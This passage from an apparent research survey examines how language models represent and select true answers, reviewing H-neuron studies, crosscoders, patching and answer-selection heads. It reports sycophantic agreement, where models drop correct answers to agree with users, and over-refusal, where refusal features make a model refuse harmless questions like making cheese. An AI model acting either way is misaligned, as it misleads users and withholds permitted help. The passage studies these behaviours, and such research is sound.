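| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
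| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so its classifier used only about nine of them. That classifier did worse than guessing on questions about invented things. A question about an invented medicine has no correct answer, so the faithful responses must be those where the model declines to answer. The last column therefore measures how well the neurons separate answering from declining, and random neurons in Mistral-7B could also do that fairly well.

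A more serious limitation is that the procedure never compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The questions that a model always gets right are probably about better-known people and places than the ones it always gets wrong. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar names would separate the two groups even if its activity did not depend on whether an answer is true.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a medical study, predicted the errors of four models with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86. It used neurons in a single layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer. Much of the predictive signal may therefore come from the question, although the model could already have settled on an answer internally.

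The signal also depends on the task. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers for five instruct models on six kinds of task: trivia, law, financial sentiment, school science, moral judgement and flaws in code. The classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on the task they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements, so it was systematically wrong.

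Vaddi and Vaddi interpret such reversals as interference between the mechanisms for different domains. But several of these tasks have only two or three possible answers, and a model's errors may be concentrated on one of them. If a model says "yes" too often in one task and "no" too often in another, neurons that are simply more active when it says "yes" will predict errors in the first task and correct answers in the second.

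### Whether the signal is in those particular neurons

When two neurons carry the same information, an L1 penalty can drop either one almost arbitrarily. Suppose their shares are always equal and their weights must add up to 1. The L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, is 1 however the weight is divided between them, so tiny differences in the data determine which neuron gets it, and the other may drop out. An L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is 1 if one neuron has all the weight but 0.5 if each has half, so both stay in.

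Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for H-neurons in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They repeated the original procedure, slightly modified, on Gemma 3 4B and its medical relative MedGemma 4B. Detection still worked, with an AUROC for Gemma of 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.97 on BioASQ, though only 0.63 on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Their claim to exceed the original results compares two different quantities, their AUROC minus 0.5 and the original difference in accuracy between selected and random neurons.

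They then ran three checks on the neurons selected in Gemma:

| Question set | Neurons selected | With a close correlate | Overlap between resamples | Also ranked highest under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

A close correlate is an unselected neuron whose correlation with the selected one is above 0.7 or below −0.7. In total, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had one. For the fourth column, Cavus and colleagues refitted the classifier on five random resamples of the training data and divided the number of neurons selected in both of two fits by the number selected in either. If two fits each select ten neurons, a value of 0.47 means they share about six. The last column compares the selected neurons with an equal number of top-ranked neurons from a classifier with an L2 penalty.

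These checks suggest that the selected neurons are representatives of larger groups. Transfer between question sets also suggests this, because the NQ-Open classifier reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ even though no neuron was selected on both sets. One neuron in layer 16 recurred across two question sets in Gemma and again in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues suggest testing it by itself, but its reappearance in MedGemma is weak evidence that it is special, because the two models are closely related.

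In the medical study, Vankadaru and colleagues found that selected neurons beat random ones from the same layer mainly in sets of fewer than about 50. With about 300 neurons, random sets did about as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, 500 random neurons gave an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best result and 0.815 for the whole layer. Gao and colleagues also compared their neurons with random sets of equal size, but in most of their models these sets were very small. Beating such small random sets shows that the chosen neurons capture the signal efficiently, but not that other neurons lack it.

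### What happens when the neurons change

Gao and colleagues tested how the H-neurons affect behaviour by multiplying their activations by a factor α between 0 and 3. Because a single neuron contributes little to its layer's output, this also multiplies its share of that output by roughly α. They measured four kinds of compliance: answering a question with a false premise, accepting false information in the prompt, abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, and following harmful instructions.

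Compliance generally rose with α on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The units are apparently percentage points per unit of α, which would mean a rise of about 7 to 9 points over the whole range. The rise was not always steady, and in Gemma-3-4B the tendency to give in to objections grew and then declined. Gao and colleagues conclude that these neurons encode a general tendency to go along with the user, even when this makes answers less accurate. However, they do not describe repeating the experiment with randomly chosen neurons, so some of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model.

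None of these tests measures whether suppressing the neurons makes ordinary factual answers more accurate. TriviaQA accuracy with the neurons suppressed was one of two criteria for setting the strength of the L1 penalty. That criterion counted against any set of neurons whose suppression damaged recall, so the final set was chosen partly because suppressing it did not harm recall.

Cavus and colleagues did measure factual accuracy, using 500 questions and five random seeds for each condition:

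| Model and questions | Selected neurons silenced | No change | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.472 | 0.496 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.477 | 0.486 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

They take the table as confirmation that these neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones. But if the neurons caused false answers, silencing them should have raised accuracy, and instead it lowered accuracy in both models. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy, so both changes seem more likely to have disrupted the models' processing than to have controlled whether answers were true.

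The selected neurons also did poorly in the comparison with random neurons. Silencing the selected neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it by 1.4, or 58% as much. This fails Eftekharizadeh's standard, which requires the control to produce less than half of the real effect. In MedGemma, silencing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the drop from silencing the selected ones.

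The reported p-values, below 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma, come from comparing the silenced model with the unchanged one, not with the random control. The MedGemma result also seems to depend on pooling the five runs. A drop of 0.9 points is four or five questions in 500. Even if five answers changed from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, an exact test would give a p-value of about 0.06. If the runs used the same questions, the pooled answers are not independent.

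The drop in accuracy could still be consistent with Gao and colleagues' account, because Cavus and colleagues counted explicit refusals as incorrect. If silencing the neurons made the models less inclined to please users, the models might have answered "I don't know" more often, which would lower measured accuracy without adding false statements. Reporting wrong answers and refusals separately would show whether this happened. Cavus and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check whether the intervention harmed the models' general abilities.

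Other attempts in 2026 to reduce errors by changing such neurons mostly failed. Vaddi and Vaddi silenced the selected neurons in three models, and the error rate on the task used to select them rose by a nonsignificant 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316). Tripling the neurons' activations also had almost no effect. Vankadaru and colleagues tried selected neurons and two kinds of direction across 16 combinations of models and question sets and found no reliable way to control errors. Their selected neurons did not do meaningfully better than random ones.

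Fake citations appear to be an exception. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for references on computer science topics and looked for neurons linked to errors in each part of a reference. To deal with correlated neurons, they combined L1 and L2 penalties and kept only neurons selected in more than 12 of 20 fits, each on a random half of the data. No neuron passed this test when they scrambled the labels.

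Silencing the 224 neurons for titles raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and silencing those for authors raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Silencing the neurons for years and venues made those fields less accurate, and silencing those for DOIs, the identifiers of published papers, barely changed DOI accuracy. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so the difference between two title scores has a standard error of nearly 6 points even if the references are independent. The 6.5-point gain for titles could easily be chance.

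Random neurons lowered title accuracy to 59.9%, which makes the selected neurons look much better by comparison. A drop that large is strange in a model with 1.77 million neurons, especially since random neurons had almost no effect in Vaddi and Vaddi's experiment. Quadrupling the title neurons cut title accuracy to 4.7%, but it also reduced correct author lists to zero and badly damaged the other fields, so it seems to have disrupted the whole reference. Because the model could choose which papers to cite, it may have produced more real titles by citing better-known work, without becoming better at preferring a real title to a plausible invented one.

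### Where the signal comes from

Gao and colleagues also asked whether post-training creates the H-neurons. They took the classifiers fitted to the instruct models and applied them to the base models without retraining. They ended each prompt with "Answer:" and stopped generation at the first line break, so that the base models would answer in a similar form. The AUROC was clearly above chance in all six models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and on TriviaQA it exceeded 0.86 in both Mistral models.

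They then compared each neuron's weights before and after post-training using cosine distance, and ranked the neurons from 0 (changed most) to 1 (changed least). Typical neurons would average 0.5. The H-neurons averaged 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models, so in most models post-training changed them less than average.

The transfer result supports the view that the signal predates post-training, as does the evidence on truth directions. The stability of the weights is weaker evidence. Gao and colleagues compared the output weights and one of two sets of input weights, but not the other set, the gate, which helps determine when a neuron is active. Cosine distance also ignores changes in the length of a weight vector. Finally, unchanged weights do not show that a neuron fires as strongly as before or has the same effect, which is also a limitation of Du and colleagues'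 comparison of entropy neurons.

The test also starts from H-neurons, which predict errors in the instruct model, and checks whether they predict errors in the base model too. Post-training could add a separate component that promotes correct answers, and the result would be the same. To find out whether the H-neurons' role changed, a researcher would have to scale them in both models and compare the effects on the truth margin.

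Fitting separate classifiers to a base model and its instruct version and comparing the neurons they select would be misleading without a baseline. Two classifiers fitted to resampled data from the same model may share only about six in ten of their selected neurons, so a similar overlap between the base and instruct models would not be evidence that post-training had changed anything.

Post-training may do little to make citations more accurate, in which case there is little improvement for an internal mechanism to explain. Chen and colleagues asked the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B for 15 references at a time. The base version got 32.5% of titles and 10.3% of author lists right, and the instruct version got 34.4% and 9.1%.

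### Comparing answers to the same question

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, came closer to testing for a truth selector. For each question, they appended each candidate answer in turn and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token. A neuron scored a point if its activation was highest for the correct answer. They also looked for neurons that were least active for the correct answer. Most neurons performed at chance level, but a few did far better. On science questions with eight options, where guessing gets 12.5%, they give 35.1% as an example of a single neuron's accuracy, which luck cannot explain.

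They then used 30 labelled examples to choose the best 0.1% of neurons and combined their votes to answer new questions. In Gemma-2-2B-it, the vote was right 70.3% of the time on average across ten benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability. So the activations contained information about the correct answer that the model's ranking of the answers did not reflect.

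That information may still be about plausibility. In several of the benchmarks, including HellaSwag, the "correct" answer is the most plausible continuation of a text. Neurons chosen on HellaSwag scored 71.5% on the science questions, almost as high as the 74.7% for neurons chosen on those questions. We would expect this if both sets of neurons respond to how well an answer fits. Liu and colleagues also included the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, in which the form of the options can reveal the correct one.

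The experiment has other limits as evidence for a truth selector. It used only instruct models and did not intervene on the neurons. It also read the activations after the whole answer was in the text, too late to influence the choice of that answer.

On a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, the most accurate neuron's activations for correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily across questions, because the range of activations varied by question. Within a question, the correct answer usually still had the higher activation. Comparing answers to the same question is therefore useful for finding such a neuron, which a classifier that pools different questions, like the one for H-neurons, could easily miss.

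### Testing detection, control and location separately

A study can show that neurons predict errors, that changing them changes the model's answers, or that the model separates correct from false answers in those neurons in particular. Each claim needs its own test. There is good evidence that H-neurons predict errors and weak evidence that changing them affects factual accuracy, while the evidence is mostly against the third claim.

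A search for a truth selector should use pairs of answers in which each answer is correct for one question and false for another, and compare each neuron's activation between the two answers to the same question. The base model's preferred answer can again serve as the control for plausibility.

To locate the neurons that separate correct from false answers, the researcher should refit the classifier on resampled data and treat strongly correlated neurons as one group. Silencing one neuron may have little effect if others in its group carry the same information, so the researcher should silence the whole group. Comparing the effect with that of silencing equally large groups of similarly active neurons from the same layers would show whether the chosen group matters more than those around it.

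To test whether neurons control the choice of answer, researchers have to intervene at the position where the model predicts the answer. They should measure the effect on the truth margin and count refusals separately. They should also predict the direction of the effect, so that a significant change in the wrong direction counts against the claim.

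## Comparing the learned features of base and chat models

Comparing two models neuron by neuron is difficult because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders instead describe a model's activations with a much larger set of learned directions, each intended to represent one concept. Crosscoders do the same for two models at once, so they can in principle show what a chat model represents that its base model does not. If post-training adds a mechanism for choosing true answers over plausible ones, part of it might appear among the directions specific to the chat model.

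### From activations to features

Let *h* be the residual stream vector at one layer and position. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild *h* from a few entries in a dictionary of directions:

*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ.

Each *d*ⱼ is a fixed direction, *f*ⱼ is how active that direction is on this input, and *b* is a constant vector. Researchers call each direction, together with its activation, a feature or latent. The network computes *f*ⱼ by taking a weighted sum of the entries of *h*, adding an offset and setting negative results to zero. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google whose residual stream has 2,304 entries, a typical dictionary contains 73,728 features, or 32 per entry.

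*h* can be rebuilt from so many directions in endless ways, and most of them are meaningless. Training therefore minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ Σ *f*ⱼ, with each direction held at length 1. The added term is an L1 penalty like the one in the H-neuron classifier, but on activations instead of weights, and it leaves most features at zero on any given input. This assumes that a model uses only a few of its many concepts at a time, so a description with few active features is likely to pick out those concepts. A researcher then names a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

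### One dictionary for two models

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, applied crosscoders to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They ran both models on the same web pages and conversations and recorded the activations at layer 13 of 26. In a crosscoder, each feature has a single activation *f*ⱼ, which the network computes from both models' vectors together, but it has a separate direction for each model:

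*h*(base) ≈ *b*(base) + Σ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ(base)

*h*(chat) ≈ *b*(chat) + Σ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ(chat).

If a feature only helps to rebuild the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink to almost nothing during training. The researchers therefore compare the two lengths:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖*d*ⱼ(chat)‖ − ‖*d*ⱼ(base)‖) / (the larger of the two lengths)].

A feature whose base and chat directions have equal length has Δ = 0.5, and one whose base direction has zero length has Δ = 1. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, and shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

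### How a shared feature comes to look new

The standard crosscoder penalises Σ *f*ⱼ(‖*d*ⱼ(base)‖ + ‖*d*ⱼ(chat)‖). Minder and colleagues showed that this penalty can make a feature look chat-only when both models have it.

One way this happens is that the penalty removes a weak base direction altogether, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 3 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, the activation is 1, and the loss for each model is half the squared error plus the length *x* of the direction. For the chat model, ½(3 − *x*)² + *x* is smallest at *x* = 2. For the base model, ½(0.5 − *x*)² + *x* is smallest at *x* = 0. The feature gets Δ = 1, although the base model represents the concept at a sixth of the chat model's strength.

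The other artefact, latent decoupling, can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. If the concept's direction has length 1 in each model and its activation is 4, the penalty on a single shared feature is 4 × (1 + 1) = 8. Splitting the concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature gives the same total, 4 + 4 = 8, so the penalty does not favour the shared feature. In the Gemma crosscoder, 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features had nearly the same direction (cosine above 0.9). About 60% of these pairs were active mainly on different texts, which suggests that the two models sometimes use the same representation in different situations.

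An alternative called BatchTopK drops the penalty on length. It keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of inputs, here an average of 100 per input, and sets the rest to zero. A concept split into two features uses two of these activations, where a shared feature would use one, and no penalty pushes a weak base direction to zero.

Minder and colleagues checked the labels by finding the scale factor at which each feature's chat direction best fitted the base model's activations, then dividing it by the scale factor for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the table, a feature counts as falsely labelled if its ratio is above 0.6.

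| Models compared | New features, L1 | Falsely labelled | New features, BatchTopK | Falsely labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

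In the last row, the better crosscoder found no new features after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, the kind of training one would most expect to reward correct answers. But the starting model had already been post-trained, so the comparison covers only the effects of the additional training, at one layer of a small model.

### What the chat model adds

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the new features affect the output. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, added what selected features contribute in the chat model, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They then measured how far the output distribution was from the chat model's normal one, using KL divergence. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ, adding the top half reduced the divergence near the start of the response by 50%, while adding the bottom half reduced it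 by 6%. So features that look more specific to the chat model account for more of the difference in output.

However, the dictionary is far from complete. Adding all the features closed 78% of the gap near the start of the response but only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did.

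Much of the difference also concerns the format of a conversation. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the chat template's special tokens. Using the chat model's activations at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else reduced KL divergence at least as much as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. KL divergence measures the whole output distribution, much of which reflects greetings, layout and phrasing, so a feature could reduce it without affecting the truth margin.

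Many of the chat-only features have a clear meaning. Some respond to jokes, requests for a summary or harmful requests. One is strongly active on a question about the current gold price but not on a question about what determines that price, so it seems to mark information the model cannot look up.

### The false-information features

Two of the 134 chat-only features in Gemma are active when the user states something false. They are among the best candidates for something related to truth that post-training added. Feature 62019 has the highest Δ of all the chat-only features, and almost half of its activity is on template tokens. Feature 14350 is active mostly on the message itself.

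Features 62019 and 14350 may not be entirely new. Minder and colleagues fitted the features to the crosscoder's reconstructions of the two models' activations, then compared how strongly each feature's direction is present in the two models when the feature is active. The strength in the base model was 0.22 times that in the chat model for feature 62019 and 0.33 times for feature 14350. They count any ratio below 0.5 as specific to the chat model, but 114 of the 134 chat-only features have a ratio closer to zero. They also acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature learned in post-training from an older one that has become active in new situations. Since base models already have truth directions, these features could be an existing truth signal that the chat model now applies to what users say.

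There is little evidence about what the false-information features do. The only causal evidence comes from the experiment that added more than a thousand features at once, so it does not show what either of them does alone. Minder and colleagues' steering examples use refusal features instead. With either of two such features added, Gemma answered the harmless question "How do I make cheese?" with a refusal or a warning about stereotypes, then gave some information anyway.

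These two features are known to mark falsehood in the user's text, which is different from selecting an answer. The question about the actor's son called Elvis contains no false statement, so there is no obvious reason for either feature to be active when the model chooses between Perkins and Presley. They could matter if the user insisted that the answer was Presley. A feature that helped the model contradict the user would then make it more truthful by making it less compliant.

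A researcher could test this by asking each matched question in three ways: with no suggested answer, with the user suggesting the distractor, and with the user suggesting the correct answer. If removing the feature lowers the truth margin in all three cases, the feature may be part of a truth selector. If the margin falls only when the user suggests the distractor, the feature probably serves to correct users. Some of the distractors should be subtle errors, since a feature that responds to absurd claims may be detecting implausibility.

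### Features for known and unknown names

A chat model can also become more truthful by declining to answer when it does not know. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, an earlier study of the Gemma 2 models, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features that help control whether a model declines. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

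They then searched sparse autoencoders trained on the base model. They scored each feature on each of the four types by subtracting the share of unknown names on which it was active from the share of known names, and chose the feature with the highest minimum score. They reversed the subtraction to find a feature for unknown names. The known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". As a further check, they used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Features for unknown names were active more often on these titles, and features for known names less often.

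Although these features come from the base model, they change what the chat model does. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. Removing that direction from all the weights that write to the residual stream greatly reduced refusals, while adding the known-name direction reduced them only slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The removal result is more convincing because the added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector. Such a large change can push a model into states it would not normally enter.

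Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. That is plausible, since Gemma's post-training data included examples that encourage the model to refuse rather than invent an answer. Their conclusion also illustrates the "inherited but read differently" hypothesis well. To confirm it, a researcher would have to steer the base model along the same direction, using a prompt to which declining is a natural reply, and find a much smaller effect than in the chat model.

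The features control whether the model answers, not which of two answers it gives. When asked for the capital of Turkey, for example, the model recognises "Turkey", but this does not favour Ankara over Istanbul. The unknown-name direction also makes certain heads attend less to the name when they retrieve facts about it. Weaker retrieval should move both positive and negative truth margins toward zero, as a mechanism that controls confidence would. Such a mechanism could still raise a model's score on the free-answer version of TruthfulQA by making the model decline to answer more often.

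*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports related evidence from a production model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It describes signs of circuits that let the model represent the extent of its own knowledge. The researchers replace the model's MLP neurons with 30 million learned features and trace how these features influence one another on a given prompt. They then check the result by changing the corresponding features in the original model.

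In one of their examples, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Their simplified account explains the correct answer through knowledge of particular places, without a general signal for truth. If the model had associated Dallas with the wrong state, the same steps could have led to a wrong answer.

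This does not rule out a truth selector, because the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried, and even then it captured only a small part of the computation. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given. The graphs describe a single post-trained model, so a researcher would have to trace the same prompts in the base model to learn which circuits were already there after pretraining.

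### Whether the features are real

All of these findings assume that the learned features correspond to something the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this assumption on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder, including BatchTopK, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although their reconstructions explained 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. A feature that selects the true answer from two plausible ones might be active at very few positions in ordinary text, so an autoencoder could miss it and still reconstruct the activations well.

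The researchers also compared ordinary autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to those values. In one version, every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This version explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained autoencoder. A language model given a description of a feature was 88% accurate at predicting which texts would activate it, compared with 90% for the fully trained autoencoder's features. The restricted version also matched or outperformed the fully trained one at changing one fact about a subject while leaving others unchanged.

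"Random" is too strong for that version, though, because training could still change the restricted directions a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction that training favours, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. When the directions were completely fixed, the explained variance fell to 58%, and the score for changing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6.

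But even completely fixed directions matched the trained ones on one test. The best single feature for recognising a concept, such as the topic of a news article, was 70% accurate in both cases. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They did not test crosscoders, and they present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

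This objection applies to the unknown-name feature because that feature is the best of a very large number of candidates. Ferrando and colleagues compared its steering effect with that of ten random features from the trained dictionary. A stricter comparison would repeat the whole search in a dictionary with random directions and steer with the best feature found there. The false-information features could be checked the same way. If a random dictionary also contained a feature that detected users' false statements and changed the reply as much, the crosscoder would have added little.

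A truth selector could also be too small to distinguish from the other changes post-training makes. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used features from a model before fine-tuning to look for what the training had added. The signal they were looking for was about ten times smaller than the total change, too small to separate from harmless changes in format.

BatchTopK makes small new features harder to find because it favours shared ones. Minder and colleagues explain that a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total by 1.2, so it takes priority over a chat-only feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. They tried giving each model its own quota of active features. This produced more chat-only features, but the number that passed their checks did not increase.

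Activations at layer 13 also cannot show what later layers do with them, and in Mistral-7B the gap between the leading answers appeared only in the last few layers. If post-training merely connected an existing truth signal to the answer in those layers, the truth feature at layer 13 could look the same in both models.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes the method as a first step for discovery that needs rigorous validation. To look for a truth selector, it would make sense to train crosscoders at several late layers and include many matched questions in the training text, so that features for choosing an answer are active often enough to be learned. The next step would be to remove both shared and chat-only features in both models and measure the truth margin.

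## Intervening on the heads and layers that choose the answer

Features and directions describe what a model represents, but its choice between two answers depends on what information reaches the position where it answers. Only attention heads carry information between positions, so they are a natural place to look for a truth selector. If researchers can find the heads that determine the answer, intervening on them in both the base and the post-trained model should show whether post-training gave new heads this role or changed the strength of existing ones.

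### Patching one pair of answers

Activation patching compares two runs of the same model. In the example of the Turkish cities, one prompt is "The capital of Turkey is" and the other is "The largest city in Turkey is". Let *D* be the logit of Ankara minus the logit of Istanbul. Suppose *D* is 2 for the first prompt (the clean run) and −3 for the second (the corrupted run, although its answer is correct here too). The researcher saves the output of one attention head at the last position of the clean run, then repeats the corrupted run with the saved output in place of the head's own. If *D* comes out at −1, the normalised effect is

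(*D* patched − *D* corrupted) / (*D* clean − *D* corrupted) = (−1 + 3) / (2 + 3) = 0.4.

A value of 0 means that the copy changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean run's preference.

A head that responds to correctness could produce an effect of 0.4, but so could a head that only passes on the word "capital", because Ankara is correct in the clean run and Istanbul in the corrupted one. A different donor run helps distinguish the two. If copying the head's output from "The capital of France is" moves *D* to −1.2, the effect is 0.36, and nearly all of the original 0.4 came from the request for a capital.

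The ratio is also unstable when the two runs have nearly equal values of *D*. If the values are only 0.2 apart, a shift of 0.1 gives a ratio of 0.5, and a few such pairs can dominate an average. Leaving out pairs whose gap is below a cutoff fixed in advance is safer.

### What patching, ablation and steering each test

Patching detects only what differs between the two runs. Suppose the head in the example adds 1.5 to *D* in the clean run and −0.5 in the corrupted run, and later layers are unaffected by changes in it. Patching it moves *D* by 2, while ablating it, which removes its output altogether, lowers *D* by 1.5 in the clean run. If another head adds 1 to *D* in both runs, patching it has no effect, but ablating it lowers *D* by 1 in each run. This head favours Ankara on both questions, which helps on one and hurts on the other.

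Ablation therefore shows how much the model depends on everything a head does, including functions unrelated to the choice under study. It can also understate a head's role, because other heads sometimes compensate for the loss.

Steering shows that later layers respond to a change the researcher has chosen, but not that the model normally makes such a change itself. The size of the response can also mislead. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) had three other models argue for a wrong option in a prompt to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then took the 100 features that this pressure had changed most and reset them to their usual values. The probability of the suggested option fell by 21.9 percentage points, but the probability of the correct option rose by only 3.5. Most of the rest went to the other two wrong options. The truth margin against the suggested option would have improved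 considerably, even though the model was only slightly more likely to answer correctly.

### When fast approximations mislead

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so patching each one separately takes 1,024 runs for every pair of prompts. A common shortcut, attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of *D*, meaning how fast *D* changes with each head's output in the corrupted run. The estimate for a head is

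(clean output − corrupted output) · gradient.

This assumes that later layers respond linearly. Later attention heads often respond nonlinearly, because a softmax turns their attention scores into weights between 0 and 1. Suppose the patched head influences where a later head attends. Let *s* be the difference between the later head's attention scores for two options, and suppose that the later head adds 4σ(*s*) to *D*, where σ is again the logistic function. If patching moves *s* from −5 to 5, *D* rises by 3.9, but the gradient predicts a rise of only 0.27 because the curve is almost flat at −5. If patching instead moves *s* from 0 to 5, the gradient predicts a rise of 5, but *D* rises by only 2.

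The patched head's own softmax causes no such error, because the formula uses the head's actual outputs from both runs. The error affects heads that work by changing where later heads attend, which a truth selector could well do. The shortcut is still useful for listing candidates to patch properly. A researcher should also patch a random sample of the remaining heads to see how many the gradient missed.

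### Heads that attend to the correct option

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, describe answer-selection heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which carry the correct option of a multiple-choice question forward to the place where the model answers. These heads are the closest thing in this literature to a mechanism that selects true answers. The researchers present the work as preliminary, like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

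An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier one. The dot product of the query and a key is the attention score, which determines how much the head attends to that key's position. If both vectors are written as sums of learned features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, and researchers can see which pairs raise or lower it. In the answer-selection heads, a query feature for needing a multiple-choice answer combines with a "correct answer" feature in the keys to raise the correct option's score. The head therefore attends to that option and carries its letter to the current position.

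Goel and colleagues used 129 two-option questions, all of which the model answered correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases, but the heads gave the two options similar attention, often slightly more to the wrong one.

They traced this to a refusal feature that is active elsewhere when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. This feature in the queries combined with harm-detection features in the keys to lower the attention score. That pair's effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, even when they changed only the queries of some middle-layer heads. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably help,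 so their account of the interference is incomplete.

With two options, an accuracy of 48.1% is about what guessing would produce. A consistent preference for the wrong option would have pushed it far below 50%. The refusal feature therefore seems to disable the model's ability to choose the correct answer more than it makes the model choose the wrong one, though Goel and colleagues describe the behaviour as withholding the correct answer.

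It is also unclear whether the "correct answer" feature marks the true option or the one the model would normally choose. The model got every question right without the harmful statement, so these were always the same option. Testing questions on which the model is confidently wrong would separate the two. The reported interventions changed the refusal and harm features but not the "correct answer" feature, so its causal role is inferred from the attention scores.

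The researchers also tested a base model but report only its answers. It answered every question correctly, even with the statement of harmful intent, so choosing the correct option on these easy questions does not require post-training. The interference appears only after post-training. It is still unknown whether the base model uses the same heads, and whether post-training created the refusal mechanism or extended an older one to new situations.

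### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* provides the missing comparison of individual heads, but for sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user. The researchers chose multiple-choice science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly, but got wrong once the user had said something like "I believe the answer is (B)".

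They copied the whole residual stream vector at the last position from the run without an opinion into two other runs, one layer at a time. One run included the wrong opinion. The other had no opinion but swapped the letters of two options, so the correct answer had a new letter. In the run with swapped letters, copying had almost no effect before layer 17 and then quickly restored the original letter. In the run with the opinion, copying began to help at about layer 12, so the opinion reaches the last position several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

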